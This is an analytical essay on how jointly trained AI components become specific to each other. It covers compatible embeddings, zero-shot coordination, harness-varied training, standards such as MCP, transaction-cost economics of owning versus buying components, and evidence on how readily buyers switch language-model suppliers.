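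$$L(W_{\text{new}}, E_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L(W_{\text{old}}, E_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of the new encoder with its own classifier. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the new encoder's loss with the old classifier, whose weights stay frozen. The new encoder therefore has to learn a representation that suits both classifiers.

They tested this by searching a stored collection of faces. The old encoder had trained on half of the people in a data set and the new ones on all of them. The table shows the percentage of faces identified at a fixed rate of false matches. The ranges cover three versions of the method.

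| Encoder for the new photograph | Encoder for the stored photographs | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3 |
| New, trained normally | Old | 0.0 |
| New, trained for compatibility | Old | 67.2–70.7 |
| New, trained for compatibility | The same new encoder | 73.6–74.4 |
| New, trained normally | The same new encoder | 76.9 |

Training for compatibility lowered the new encoder's score by about 3 points when the company re-encoded everything, but spared the company from having to do so at once. Simply penalising the distance between old and new embeddings failed, with an identification rate of 0.5%. Compatibility training also failed for one pair of encoders, where the developers had trained the old one with a different kind of loss.

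Later work mostly tries to reduce the burden on the new encoder. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, found that backward compatibility can significantly hinder the new encoder. They instead have the old system store extra information about each image, so that a later developer can convert the old embeddings to the new format. This improved retrieval accuracy on ImageNet by 18.1% over backward-compatible training. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) makes a similar criticism, that new features distinguish items less well when they have to match flawed old ones.

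Another approach leaves the new encoder's space unchanged and learns a map from it to the old one. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) trains the map together with the new encoder, and is designed for many successive updates. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) uses a rotation, which preserves distances and angles in the new space. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that, in a commercial system, other teams had to retrain their models when the embeddings those models used changed, and a migration could take months. Its tests on live traffic found no loss of performance when a linear map converted the new embeddings back to the previous version.

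### Training with many partners

When a component trains with only one partner, nothing discourages the pair from forming conventions that other components don't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they score 0.11 on average when paired. A player playing with a stranger should choose the 0.9 lever, because it's the only one that stands out.

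Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\bigr]$$

$J$ is the expected score of the two players' strategies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two colours. An agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice if its partner's labels keep changing. The relabelling resembles the reordering of hidden units that makes separately trained networks incompatible.

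Other-play was tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints. Out of a maximum of 25, agents trained in the usual way scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged, at 23.93. Also training agents to predict which cards were playable raised the score with agents from other runs to 22.07. In a small trial, 20 members of a board-game club scored 15.75 with an agent trained this way and 9.15 with a leading conventional one.

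Training with more partners is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents together, and it didn't help them play with outsiders, perhaps because a population can settle on a convention just as a pair can. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can also fall short, because it can have several equally good solutions that don't work with each other. They proved that a rule for choosing among these solutions solves the problem, but the rule is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

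Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied varied training to language models and their harnesses. This comes close to the controlled comparison that studies of finished models lacked. They divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of the tools' results, the handling of earlier conversation, and the required way of working. With three versions of each part, there are 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice. These are the results for a 30-billion-weight model on one set of general office tasks:

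| Training | Base harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness scored 11.7 points lower on unseen combinations than in the base harness, while the model with varied training scored only 1.0 point lower. Varied training therefore removed nearly all of the dependence on the features that Bai and colleagues had varied, and it lowered the base harness score by 0.2 points. It helped less with Claude Code, which neither model had trained in. Scores there were 13.8 points below the base harness with training in one harness and 10.0 points below with varied training. Claude Code may also be harder than the base harness for models of this kind, whatever their training.

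The base harness was also a weak point of comparison. Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model separately in each of four harnesses and averaged the results over three sets of tasks. Training in the base harness gave the worst results. Varied training scored 40.9 in the unseen combinations, compared with 31.1 to 35.8 for the single harnesses. In Claude Code, it scored 37.2, compared with 28.6 to 36.1, so it was only 1.1 points ahead of the best single harness.

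The choice of harnesses mattered as well as the number. With the same total amount of training, using all 243 harnesses did worse than using the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. A random set of 18 also did worse than the chosen set. Varied training may therefore mostly require extra engineering work to design the variations, rather than more training.

### Narrowing the connection

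Developers can also limit what components exchange, which leaves less room for private codes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a representation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. Most of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but joint training can use any of it. Unlike these numbers, words have roughly fixed meanings because they are used by millions of other people and in millions of documents.

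Plain text is the most widely used standard interface between AI components, and the small gains from jointly training retrievers and language models suggest that using it often sacrifices little performance. The loss is larger when the receiving component needs information that is hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of a road. Components that communicate through text can also still come to depend on conventions specific to their training setup, as shown by the models that failed after a small change in their harness.

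The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025, standardises how harnesses connect to tools. A program that offers tools sends the harness each tool's name, description and input format. The harness shows these to the model and returns the model's calls in a fixed message format. Connecting 10 harnesses to 50 services could take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but only 60 implementations of a shared protocol, one for each harness and service. Tool developers still choose the names and descriptions, so a model that has learned to call `read_file` can still call it where no such tool exists.

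Drexler proposed a wider shared channel in a 2021 report on quasilinguistic neural representations. He argued that natural language is a poor medium for neural networks because its syntax is limited and its vocabulary is not differentiable, so gradients can't pass through it. He suggested keeping the general structure of language but replacing words with vectors and sentences with graphs that link them. Systems could then share knowledge by writing to a common store. If the vectors meant the same thing to every system, this would answer part of Shah's objection that services exchanging vectors become entangled. Establishing that common meaning is the difficult part, and Drexler offered the idea as a direction for research, not as a tested design.

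FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (2025), achieves something similar by freezing part of the network. Its developers wanted organisations to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each contributor freezes a copy of the same public model and trains an additional expert alongside it on private data. The experts never train together, but they use compatible coordinates because each learns to work with the same frozen layers. The developers can then combine the experts in one model with a router. A user who lacks permission to use certain data can leave out the expert trained on it.

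On 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41%. It also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together with the same amount of computing. In this case, training components separately against a common part caused no measurable loss in performance. The models tested had up to 37 billion weights, and the test doesn't establish whether a larger joint training run would have done better than the combined model.

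### The standard as a new dependence

The performance lost by adopting a standard depends on how good the common option is. In the lever game, players lose 0.1 points by coordinating with strangers because the lever that stands out is worth 0.9. If it were worth 0.3, it would still be the best choice with a stranger, but the loss would be 0.7. The losses in these experiments may be small partly because a good common format already existed. The experiments also compare a constrained component with an unconstrained one of the same design. A developer who didn't need a replaceable part might have chosen a different design, so the full loss could be larger.

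Components built to a standard depend on that standard. Relative representations work only between components that use matching anchors, and a FlexOlmo expert is of little use without the public model it trained with. If the developers replaced that model with a better one, the contributors would probably have to retrain their experts. This dependence is usually less dangerous than dependence on one partner, because a component that fits a widely used standard loses little value when any one customer leaves, like Peter Klein's machine for a common screw.

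Hold-up would require someone who can change the standard or charge for it. Nobody owns English, and an organisation that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies. Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025, which makes it harder for one company to change the terms. A company that rents out access to a private encoder is in a stronger position, because if it withdraws the encoder, customers can no longer embed new queries for their existing indexes and have to re-encode their documents or rely on translation.

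Standards also become outdated, even when nobody owns them. Shen and colleagues trained three face encoders in sequence, each to be compatible only with the one immediately before it. When matching faces against photographs encoded by the first, the second identified 39.0% and the third only 36.1%, although the third was the better encoder. Both did better than the first encoder's own 22.6%, but most of the third encoder's improvement was unavailable until someone re-encoded the photographs.

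## Does specificity give a reason to own a component instead of buying it?

A company has a reason to own a specific component if buying it from an outside supplier under contract would cost more than owning it. Studies of car parts and coal show that companies form closer ties when assets are specific, but often through long contracts rather than mergers. The evidence is less clear where technology changes fast. Joint training is hard to buy and sell, but two companies may be able to avoid merging if each can keep a copy of what they trained.

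### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

*Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) compares three ways of organising a transaction. In a market, two independent companies trade at an agreed price and the courts settle disputes. In a hierarchy, one company owns both stages of production and a manager settles disputes. In a hybrid, the companies stay separate but add safeguards to their contract, such as audits and private arbitration.

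An independent supplier keeps every dollar it saves, whereas a division gains little from saving a dollar if its parent covers its costs. This favours buying generic components on the market. As specificity rises, a hybrid of market and hierarchy becomes the better choice, followed by hierarchy, in which the firm owns the component.

Some of the extra cost comes from hold-up between the components' owners, and the quasi-rent limits how much either can demand. The rest comes from slow adjustment, which can happen even if both owners behave well. Suppose the encoder's owner finds a better representation. The classifier's owner has to retrain before either benefits, and the two must first agree on when to switch, who pays, and who bears the loss if the new version does worse. Steven Tadelis and Williamson describe similar trouble at Boeing in 2007. Suppliers of parts for the 787 were preoccupied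 with their own problems, and production fell seriously behind. The problem eased when Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

Tadelis and Williamson also built a formal model of the choice between market and hierarchy. Let $\rho$ be the probability that something happens that the contract doesn't cover, and $\sigma$ the probability that no other supplier could make the necessary change. The buyer then has to pay for a costly adjustment with probability

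$$s = \sigma\rho$$

In their numerical example, suppliers cut production costs more effectively in a market, but adjustments are cheaper in a hierarchy. The table shows the net gain under each arrangement, calculated from their formulas. It leaves out the product's value and a fixed production cost, which are the same in both.

| $s$ | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
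| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | −1.38 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

A component with $\sigma = 0.9$ that rarely needs changing, for example with $\rho = 0.2$, has $s = 0.18$, so the market is better even though the component is highly specific. If two companies have to retrain their components together every month, $\rho$ is probably close to 1 and the hierarchy is better. The crossing point of 0.5 depends on the costs chosen for the example, but specificity generally matters most when the contract is likely to need changing.

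Williamson argues that when a large company buys its suppliers, nobody can credibly promise that it will leave them alone and step in only when coordination brings a gain. The parent controls the accounts and can shift a division's profits to itself, and the division's managers may take less care of equipment they no longer own. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) adds that companies forgive their own divisions more readily than they forgive outside suppliers. An outside supplier usually has to absorb an unexpected cost, but a division with a plausible explanation can often pass it on.

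### Which side should own the assets?

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), developed a theory that also predicts *which* side should own an asset. They treat ownership as the right to decide how to use the asset in situations the contract doesn't cover. Because an owner can take the asset away if talks break down, it has a stronger position in later bargaining and so more reason to invest beforehand.

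Suppose a laboratory owns an encoder and its partner owns a classifier. Each can spend money on know-how that improves the combined system, and spending $i$ adds $20\sqrt{i}$ to the system's value. The best outcome is for each to spend 100, for a net gain of $400 - 200 = 200$. But no contract can specify this spending, and the two sides split the gains from cooperation equally after the money is spent.

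If the components are strictly complementary, each is worthless without the other. A party that walks away with only one of them gets nothing, so each side can expect only half the return on its own spending. It chooses $i$ to maximise

$$10\sqrt{i} - i$$

and spends 25. The net gain is $200 - 50 = 150$. This is underinvestment, and it occurs although neither side breaks a promise.

Now suppose the laboratory buys the classifier. If talks fail, it can run both components with newly hired staff and keep, say, 60% of what its own know-how adds, or $12\sqrt{i}$. In bargaining it gets this amount plus half of what cooperation adds beyond it, so its return on its spending is $16\sqrt{i}$ and it spends 64. The partner has given up an asset that was useless by itself, so its bargaining position is no weaker than before and it still spends 25. The net gain rises to 171. The theory therefore puts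 strictly complementary assets under one owner, who should be the party whose investment matters more.

The answer changes if a cheap adapter lets each component work with other partners. Each side could then leave with its own component and keep 60% of what its know-how adds, so each spends 64 under separate ownership. A merger would take away the acquired side's only asset and reduce its spending to 25.

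| Net gain | Separate owners | Laboratory owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component works without the other | 150 | 171 |
| Each component works with other partners | 192 | 171 |

These numbers are invented, so the size of the difference means little. But the case for common ownership depends on how well the components work elsewhere after repair.

### Where transactions are cheap

Williamson assumed that production has natural breaks where one company could sell to another. *Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) tries to explain where those breaks are. A buyer and seller have to define what is being sold, count it and pay for it, all of which takes work. Baldwin's example is a medieval smithy that makes iron pot hooks for a kitchen. Inside the smithy, everybody passes materials and information to everybody else. Only the finished hook goes to the kitchen, and both the smith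 and the cook know what a pot hook is. Baldwin calls a boundary like this a thin crossing point and expects transactions to happen there.

A company that designs laptops and another that designs disk drives for them have a thick crossing point between them. Their designs depend on each other, which Baldwin counts as a form of asset specificity, and their engineers keep exchanging questions that nobody can answer yet. If the laptop company pays only for finished drives, the drive maker has little reason to spend time on those exchanges, but paying for every exchange will produce too many. Baldwin thinks the best solution is usually a relational contract, in which the companies leave much unwritten and compensate each other fairly because they expect to keep working together. The next best is a moderately detailed formal contract, and if neither works, Baldwin thinks one company should design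 both the laptops and the drives.

A text interface billed by the token is a thin crossing point because both sides can count the tokens and the price is a simple rate. The count doesn't measure quality, and a supplier paid by the token has no direct reason to keep its answers short. But the buyer can read the answers and compare them with another supplier's.

Joint training is a thick crossing point because it is hard to define what the gradients are worth. A gradient is useful only for the weights that produced it, and its effect on the final accuracy depends on all the other gradients. If the classifier's owner were paid per gradient, it would have a reason to process more photographs than the system needs. The amount of data is not the problem. If the encoder's owner sends 512 numbers at 16 bits each for every photograph, ten million photographs take up only about 10 gigabytes, and the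 returning gradients take up the same.

Exchanging gradients and activations also reveals some of what each company owns. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the classifier's table $W$, so the encoder's owner could learn a good deal about the classifier from a large number of them. The activations sent to the classifier's owner reveal something about the encoder and the photographs. If the photographs are medical images, the companies may have no right to share the activations.

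One way around this is to pay for the result. Baldwin describes a carmaker that wanted a new plastic for car interiors in 1994. Engineers from the carmaker and the plastic company would normally have had to work closely together, but the carmaker drew up eight requirements, including strength and heat resistance, with a test for each. A buyer of an AI component could similarly specify accuracy and speed on a private set of examples and let one supplier do all the training. But the carmaker also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which it could not define or measure. The two companies had to exchange samples until they found a solution, and relied on their relationship instead of a separate payment. The tone of a writing assistant might be just as hard to specify in a contract.

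A thin crossing point makes a market possible but doesn't guarantee one. IBM's System/360 computers, introduced in the 1960s, had standard connections between modules, and other companies began selling disk drives that plugged into them. By 1980, more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. In a later retrospective, Baldwin admits to having assumed "without much thought" that the structure of firms follows the structure of products. Baldwin cites a study of notebook computers by Glenn Hoetker that tested this idea and had mixed results. Companies with more modular products changed suppliers more often but were no more likely to buy parts from outside.

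### Evidence from cars and coal

In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) ran one of the first statistical tests of this question. They examined which of 133 car components General Motors and Ford mostly made themselves, and used the engineering effort needed to develop each component as a measure of specific know-how. Components that took more effort were more likely to be made in-house. They concluded that a supplier who helps develop a part gains an advantage it can later exploit, because switching would be expensive for the carmaker (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022).

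A supplier that acquires specific know-how while developing a car part resembles a partner in joint training, which also acquires such know-how during development. But engineering effort is an imperfect measure of specificity, because a difficult part may take a lot of effort and still be useful to every carmaker. General Motors may have made such parts itself because it was better at making them. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already owns a supplier has less reason to avoid specific designs.

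Klier (1993), in *Transaction Cost Theory and Just-in-Time Manufacturing*, collected questionnaire data from the three big American carmakers and distinguished buying, making and "quasi-integration". In quasi-integration, the carmaker owns the special tools but an outside supplier uses them. Mutual commitment between carmaker and supplier consistently helped to explain which arrangement the carmaker chose. Klier argues that when each side depends on the other, threats of hold-up become less credible, so a contract can work where one might have expected a merger.

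Coal provides some of the strongest evidence that contracts can substitute for ownership. Paul Joskow (1987) studied nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. Some power stations stand next to a mine, which makes both investments highly specific to that site. Contracts for these stations lasted more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones. Many of the companies therefore responded to specificity by signing longer contracts instead of merging.

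In his Nobel lecture, Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and described them as broadly corroborative. A 2004 review by Robert David and Shin-Kap Han was less favourable, finding that just under half of about 300 statistical tests supported the theory, although specificity did better than most of its other variables. These results make specificity hard to dismiss, but most of the tests are correlational, so they cannot show that a company would have suffered hold-up if it had stayed independent.

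The best-known individual case, General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, is disputed. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that demand then grew far more than expected and that Fisher took advantage of the contract. The mark-up gave Fisher a reason to use too much labour, and they said Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. They interpreted General Motors' purchase of the whole company in 1926 as an escape from hold-up.

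In 2000 several researchers, including Coase, reexamined the historical records and rejected this account. They found that Fisher had built plants near General Motors, and that General Motors wanted the merger mainly for closer coordination and the services of the Fisher brothers. General Motors had also owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so Fisher was hardly an independent supplier. Benjamin Klein defended the hold-up explanation but shifted its focus to a dispute over a plant in Flint, Michigan. The case is weak evidence for hold-up, but it may still support the argument about slow adjustment. Companies may merge because they need to plan plants and production together, even if neither is exploiting the other.

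### When technology changes quickly

AI differs from coal in how quickly one generation of assets replaces another. In his 1985 book, Williamson admitted that innovation "plainly complicates" an account based entirely on specificity, and that rapid innovation raises much harder questions. His provisional answer was that a company can usually buy a component if competitors can easily copy improvements to it. If an improvement is proprietary and depends on specific assets, specificity favors owning the supplier, but acquiring the supplier reduces its incentive to innovate. He thought new hybrids of buying and owning might appear in such cases.

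*Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Langlois, 1988) draws on a distinction between autonomous innovations, which fit into an existing system, and systemic ones, which require changes elsewhere. Container shipping was systemic because it needed new ships and new port equipment, and neither was much use without the other. Trucks were less of a problem because many companies owned trailers they could easily modify. A single owner can coordinate a systemic change more easily, and may be the only one willing to try it, because outsiders with the right skills may not believe in the idea. By this reasoning, a faster encoder that produces the same representation is an autonomous innovation and easy to buy, while a better representation that requires retraining every classifier is systemic and easier to introduce under a single owner.

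The evidence is mixed on whether fast-changing technology leads companies to own components. Wolter and Veloso, in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, report that studies have consistently linked integration to specificity but not to technological uncertainty. In one study of the car industry, high uncertainty led companies to buy components when there were many suppliers. But makers of notebook computers brought the development of innovative displays in-house. Schilling and Steensma found that commercial uncertainty about a technology led companies to license it instead of acquiring its owner. Wolter and Veloso think the results conflict partly because researchers have failed to distinguish between kinds of innovation.

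Integration might even slow innovation. Harada (2026) argues in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies* that know-how built up for one partner can eventually become useful to everyone, and that companies may lose this benefit by merging too early. The historical argument is plausible, and general image encoders might be a similar case, but Harada's formal model gives the argument little support. Full ownership produces the highest combined return in the model, so an independent company can do better than an integrated one only if its trading partner makes a loss. A partner who foresaw that loss would presumably refuse to trade.

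### Alternatives to ownership

A long contract suits a component that seldom changes. Tadelis and Williamson mention a coal supply agreement that ran for 32 years. An AI supplier could similarly promise to keep a particular version available at a fixed price, which would protect a buyer who had built a classifier around it. A contract for improvements that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to write, and the Fisher Body agreement shows how a price formula can cause trouble when demand changes.

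Neural components can be copied, which gives their owners an option that carmakers and coal companies don't have. In the example of the strictly complementary encoder and classifier, the contract could let each party keep a copy of both components if they separate. Each could then continue with newly hired staff and keep 60% of what its know-how had added. Each would spend 64, for a combined net gain of 192, compared with 171 after a merger and 150 with separate ownership and no copies. The advantage would shrink if the former partners then competed for the same customers, and a laboratory may be unwilling to hand over weights that it also sells to others.

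The terms of a licence also matter. Baldwin describes a software company that had spread another firm's licensed code throughout its main platform. When the licence was about to expire, the code's owner could have raised the price or blocked new versions of the platform. The company assigned a team of engineers to move the licensed code into a separate module that the rest of the platform didn't need. For a neural component, a permanent licence or weights released openly on permanent terms would remove this threat for the current version of the component. Neither obliges the developer to produce the next version, so a buyer who needs frequent updates still depends on whoever produces them.

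If the supplier does the fine-tuning, the companies don't have to exchange gradients. The buyer sends examples and tests, and the supplier trains its model and charges for the result. This simplifies what passes between them, but the supplier usually keeps the tuned weights and could later raise the price of using them. The buyer can limit this risk by keeping the examples and tests, so that switching suppliers requires roughly one more training run and the wait for it. A buyer could also own an adapter and rent only the general model, much as a carmaker owns the tools that its supplier uses. Unlike those tools, which still work in another supplier's press, the adapter may be useless if the model's owner withdraws the model.

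A buyer can also protect itself with a second source. IBM wanted one for the Intel processor in its 1981 personal computer, and Intel licensed AMD to make the chip. For text interfaces, a buyer can keep a second supplier ready by sending it some of the work and checking the answers. For jointly trained components, the buyer may have to pay for a second joint training run, unless a cheap adapter will do. In the earlier encoder example, that run costs 30. It might be worth paying for in advance if the component will last several years, but not if it will be obsolete in six months.

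Ownership makes most sense when two components need frequent retraining together, no practical test captures what the buyer wants, and one side won't let the other keep a copy of its component. Private data can strengthen the case for ownership if the law or a customer forbids sharing the data with another company. But it can also make a merger pointless, since a hospital that lets one company use its patients' records has not necessarily agreed to let a new parent company use them.

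## How easily do buyers of AI models switch suppliers?

In 2025 and 2026, many buyers moved work between models within weeks, and most kept renting models from outside suppliers. This suggests that co-adaptation does not make language models highly specific to the systems built around them. If it did, companies would rarely change models, and many would train their own. But many companies that used several models still did nearly all their work with one, and two companies that started training their own, Figure and Cursor, trained them to fit their other components.

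### Turnover on a model marketplace

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can call hundreds of language models through one interface, so trying a different model can be as simple as changing a name in the request. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found rapid turnover in OpenRouter's 2025 records. The ten leading models in December processed about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. The leading supplier also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year and Google's at just over 40% mid-year, before xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model.

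A new model can gain market share by attracting new users, so a change in share doesn't prove that anyone switched. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took demand from older versions. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's coding model grew without causing any immediate fall in the use of other models. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that new models gained most of their users quickly and levelled off within weeks.

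Buyers' choices among companies that host the same open model help to separate co-adaptation from other causes of loyalty, because a buyer who changes host gets the same weights and can keep the same prompts. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity just above one for these hosts, meaning that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only slightly more than 1% in usage. Buyers should move freely to the cheapest host if co-adaptation is the main thing holding them in place, so something else must keep them where they are. Possible causes include differences in speed and reliability, or inattention. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it may miss buyers who take longer to react.

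Open models were also about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet they processed only a quarter of tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks miss some differences in quality, or that buyers worry about reputation, privacy and support. Ties to closed models could be another reason, but if so, they didn't last long. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer.

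Data on individual customers are better evidence of switching than market shares. Vercel runs a similar gateway to many models, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* compares customers' usage in June and July 2026. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, three quarters changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three fifths changed at least a quarter. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, entirely because customers chose different models. Some customers may only have moved to another model from the same supplier.

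Customers of these gateways are probably unusually willing to switch, since easy switching is much of what a gateway sells. OpenRouter is also small, with just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

### Using several suppliers at once

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that rent models through Microsoft Azure, a group that probably includes more large, established firms. The share using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. However, most of those that used two or more models gave over 90% of their usage to one of them. The researchers interpret this pattern as experimentation. The pattern doesn't establish that the companies were tied to their main model, because companies that merely preferred it could have used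 it just as heavily. These figures also count models rather than suppliers, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

The payments company Ramp records which AI suppliers its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. A few months later, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 34.4% of businesses used Anthropic and 32.3% used OpenAI. Of those using either, 52% used both, which works out to about 23% of all businesses. Ramp also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier.

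Surveys of larger or more technical users give higher figures. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 81% of companies were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* estimates that around 70% of teams run three or more models in production.

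A second supplier protects a buyer only if it can do the same task as the first. An insurer might use Claude for programming and GPT for letters to customers, and find each hard to replace for its task. Kharazian notes that the overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers could reflect such a division of work, or a trial period before businesses settle on one supplier.

Observers disagree about how costly it is to switch suppliers. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (Kharazian, 2026) calls the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal. a16z thinks switching costs are rising, and observes that many OpenAI customers keep older models because those models "work well enough". Both could be right, since a programmer can pick another model from a menu, while a company that has spent months testing a customer-service system has more work to redo.

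### What a switch requires

Suppose an insurer uses a rented model to read claims, and the model writes the date, amount and type of each claim into a database. To change suppliers, the insurer has to deal with the following:

| Item | What it can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The description of the task | Wording and workarounds that suited the old model |
| Output formats and tool calls | The database and the tools | Instructions and code that corrected the old model's mistakes |
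| Evaluations | The test claims and their correct answers | The tests, and any human review of the results |
| Fine-tuned weights | The training examples | The training run |
| Stored embeddings | The original documents | The encoding, if the encoder changes too |
| Contract and security review | Its own requirements | Negotiation, legal approval and security checks |

The first two items involve co-adaptation in a loose sense. The insurer's engineers adjusted the prompts each time the model made a mistake, but the supplier didn't train the model on those prompts. Some of the engineers' work may be useless or even harmful with a new model. For example, if the old model often left out the currency, the engineers might have written code that adds a dollar sign. If the new model already includes one, that code would produce "$$500".

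Buyers need to evaluate a new model even when nothing has co-adapted, because it may be worse, slower or more expensive. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, point out that changing one model in a system of several components can alter the accuracy, speed and cost of the whole system. Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens than others. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the market, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. At those rates, GLM-5.2 is cheaper only if its price per token is less than about 38% of GPT-5.5's.

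Fine-tuned weights are the clearest case of an investment specific to one supplier, because a fine-tuned version of a closed model usually can't run anywhere else.

Stored embeddings don't prevent the insurer from replacing its language model, because a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents receives their text, not their embeddings. The insurer can keep its search index. If it also replaces the encoder, re-encoding ten million documents of 500 tokens each would cost $500 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens.

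Contracts and security reviews can delay a switch as much as co-adaptation can, though they are unrelated to it. When GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to its Copilot coding tool, GitHub (2026) said that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for misuse, whereas none were kept for Copilot's other Claude models. A company with strict privacy rules might therefore be unable to use Fable 5, even if it already used other Claude models in Copilot.

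Responsibility for the result can also be hard to transfer. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that some work stays inside one organisation because somebody has to check it, sign it and defend it later. An audit firm could easily buy a service that extracts figures from invoices, but it can't as easily hand over responsibility for the audit. This reason for integration would remain even if every model were perfectly interchangeable.

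Two partial switches help separate technical work from other obstacles to switching. A buyer who moves to a newer model from the same supplier usually needs no new contract but may have to revise and test its prompts. A buyer who moves an open model to another host needs a new contract but few technical changes. On OpenRouter, Sonnet users moved quickly to new versions, which suggests that the switch often took little technical work, at least within a family of similar models. The slow response to price differences between hosts suggests that other obstacles remain even when there is almost no technical work.

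Whether a switch saves money also depends on how much the buyer uses the model. Suppose switching costs $30,000 and lowers the monthly bill by 30%. A company that spends $200,000 a month would recover the cost in about two weeks. A company that spends $2,000 a month would need more than four years, and both models would be obsolete by then.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using it or the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. The withdrawal is a useful natural experiment because the customers who lost the models had not chosen to leave.

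The immediate damage was loss of access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that running sessions would end and new queries would go to older models. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot but kept Claude Opus 4.8 and other Claude models. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advised customers not to rely on the automatic fallback to older models. It recommended pausing any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use, and warned that people might have to take over some processes again.

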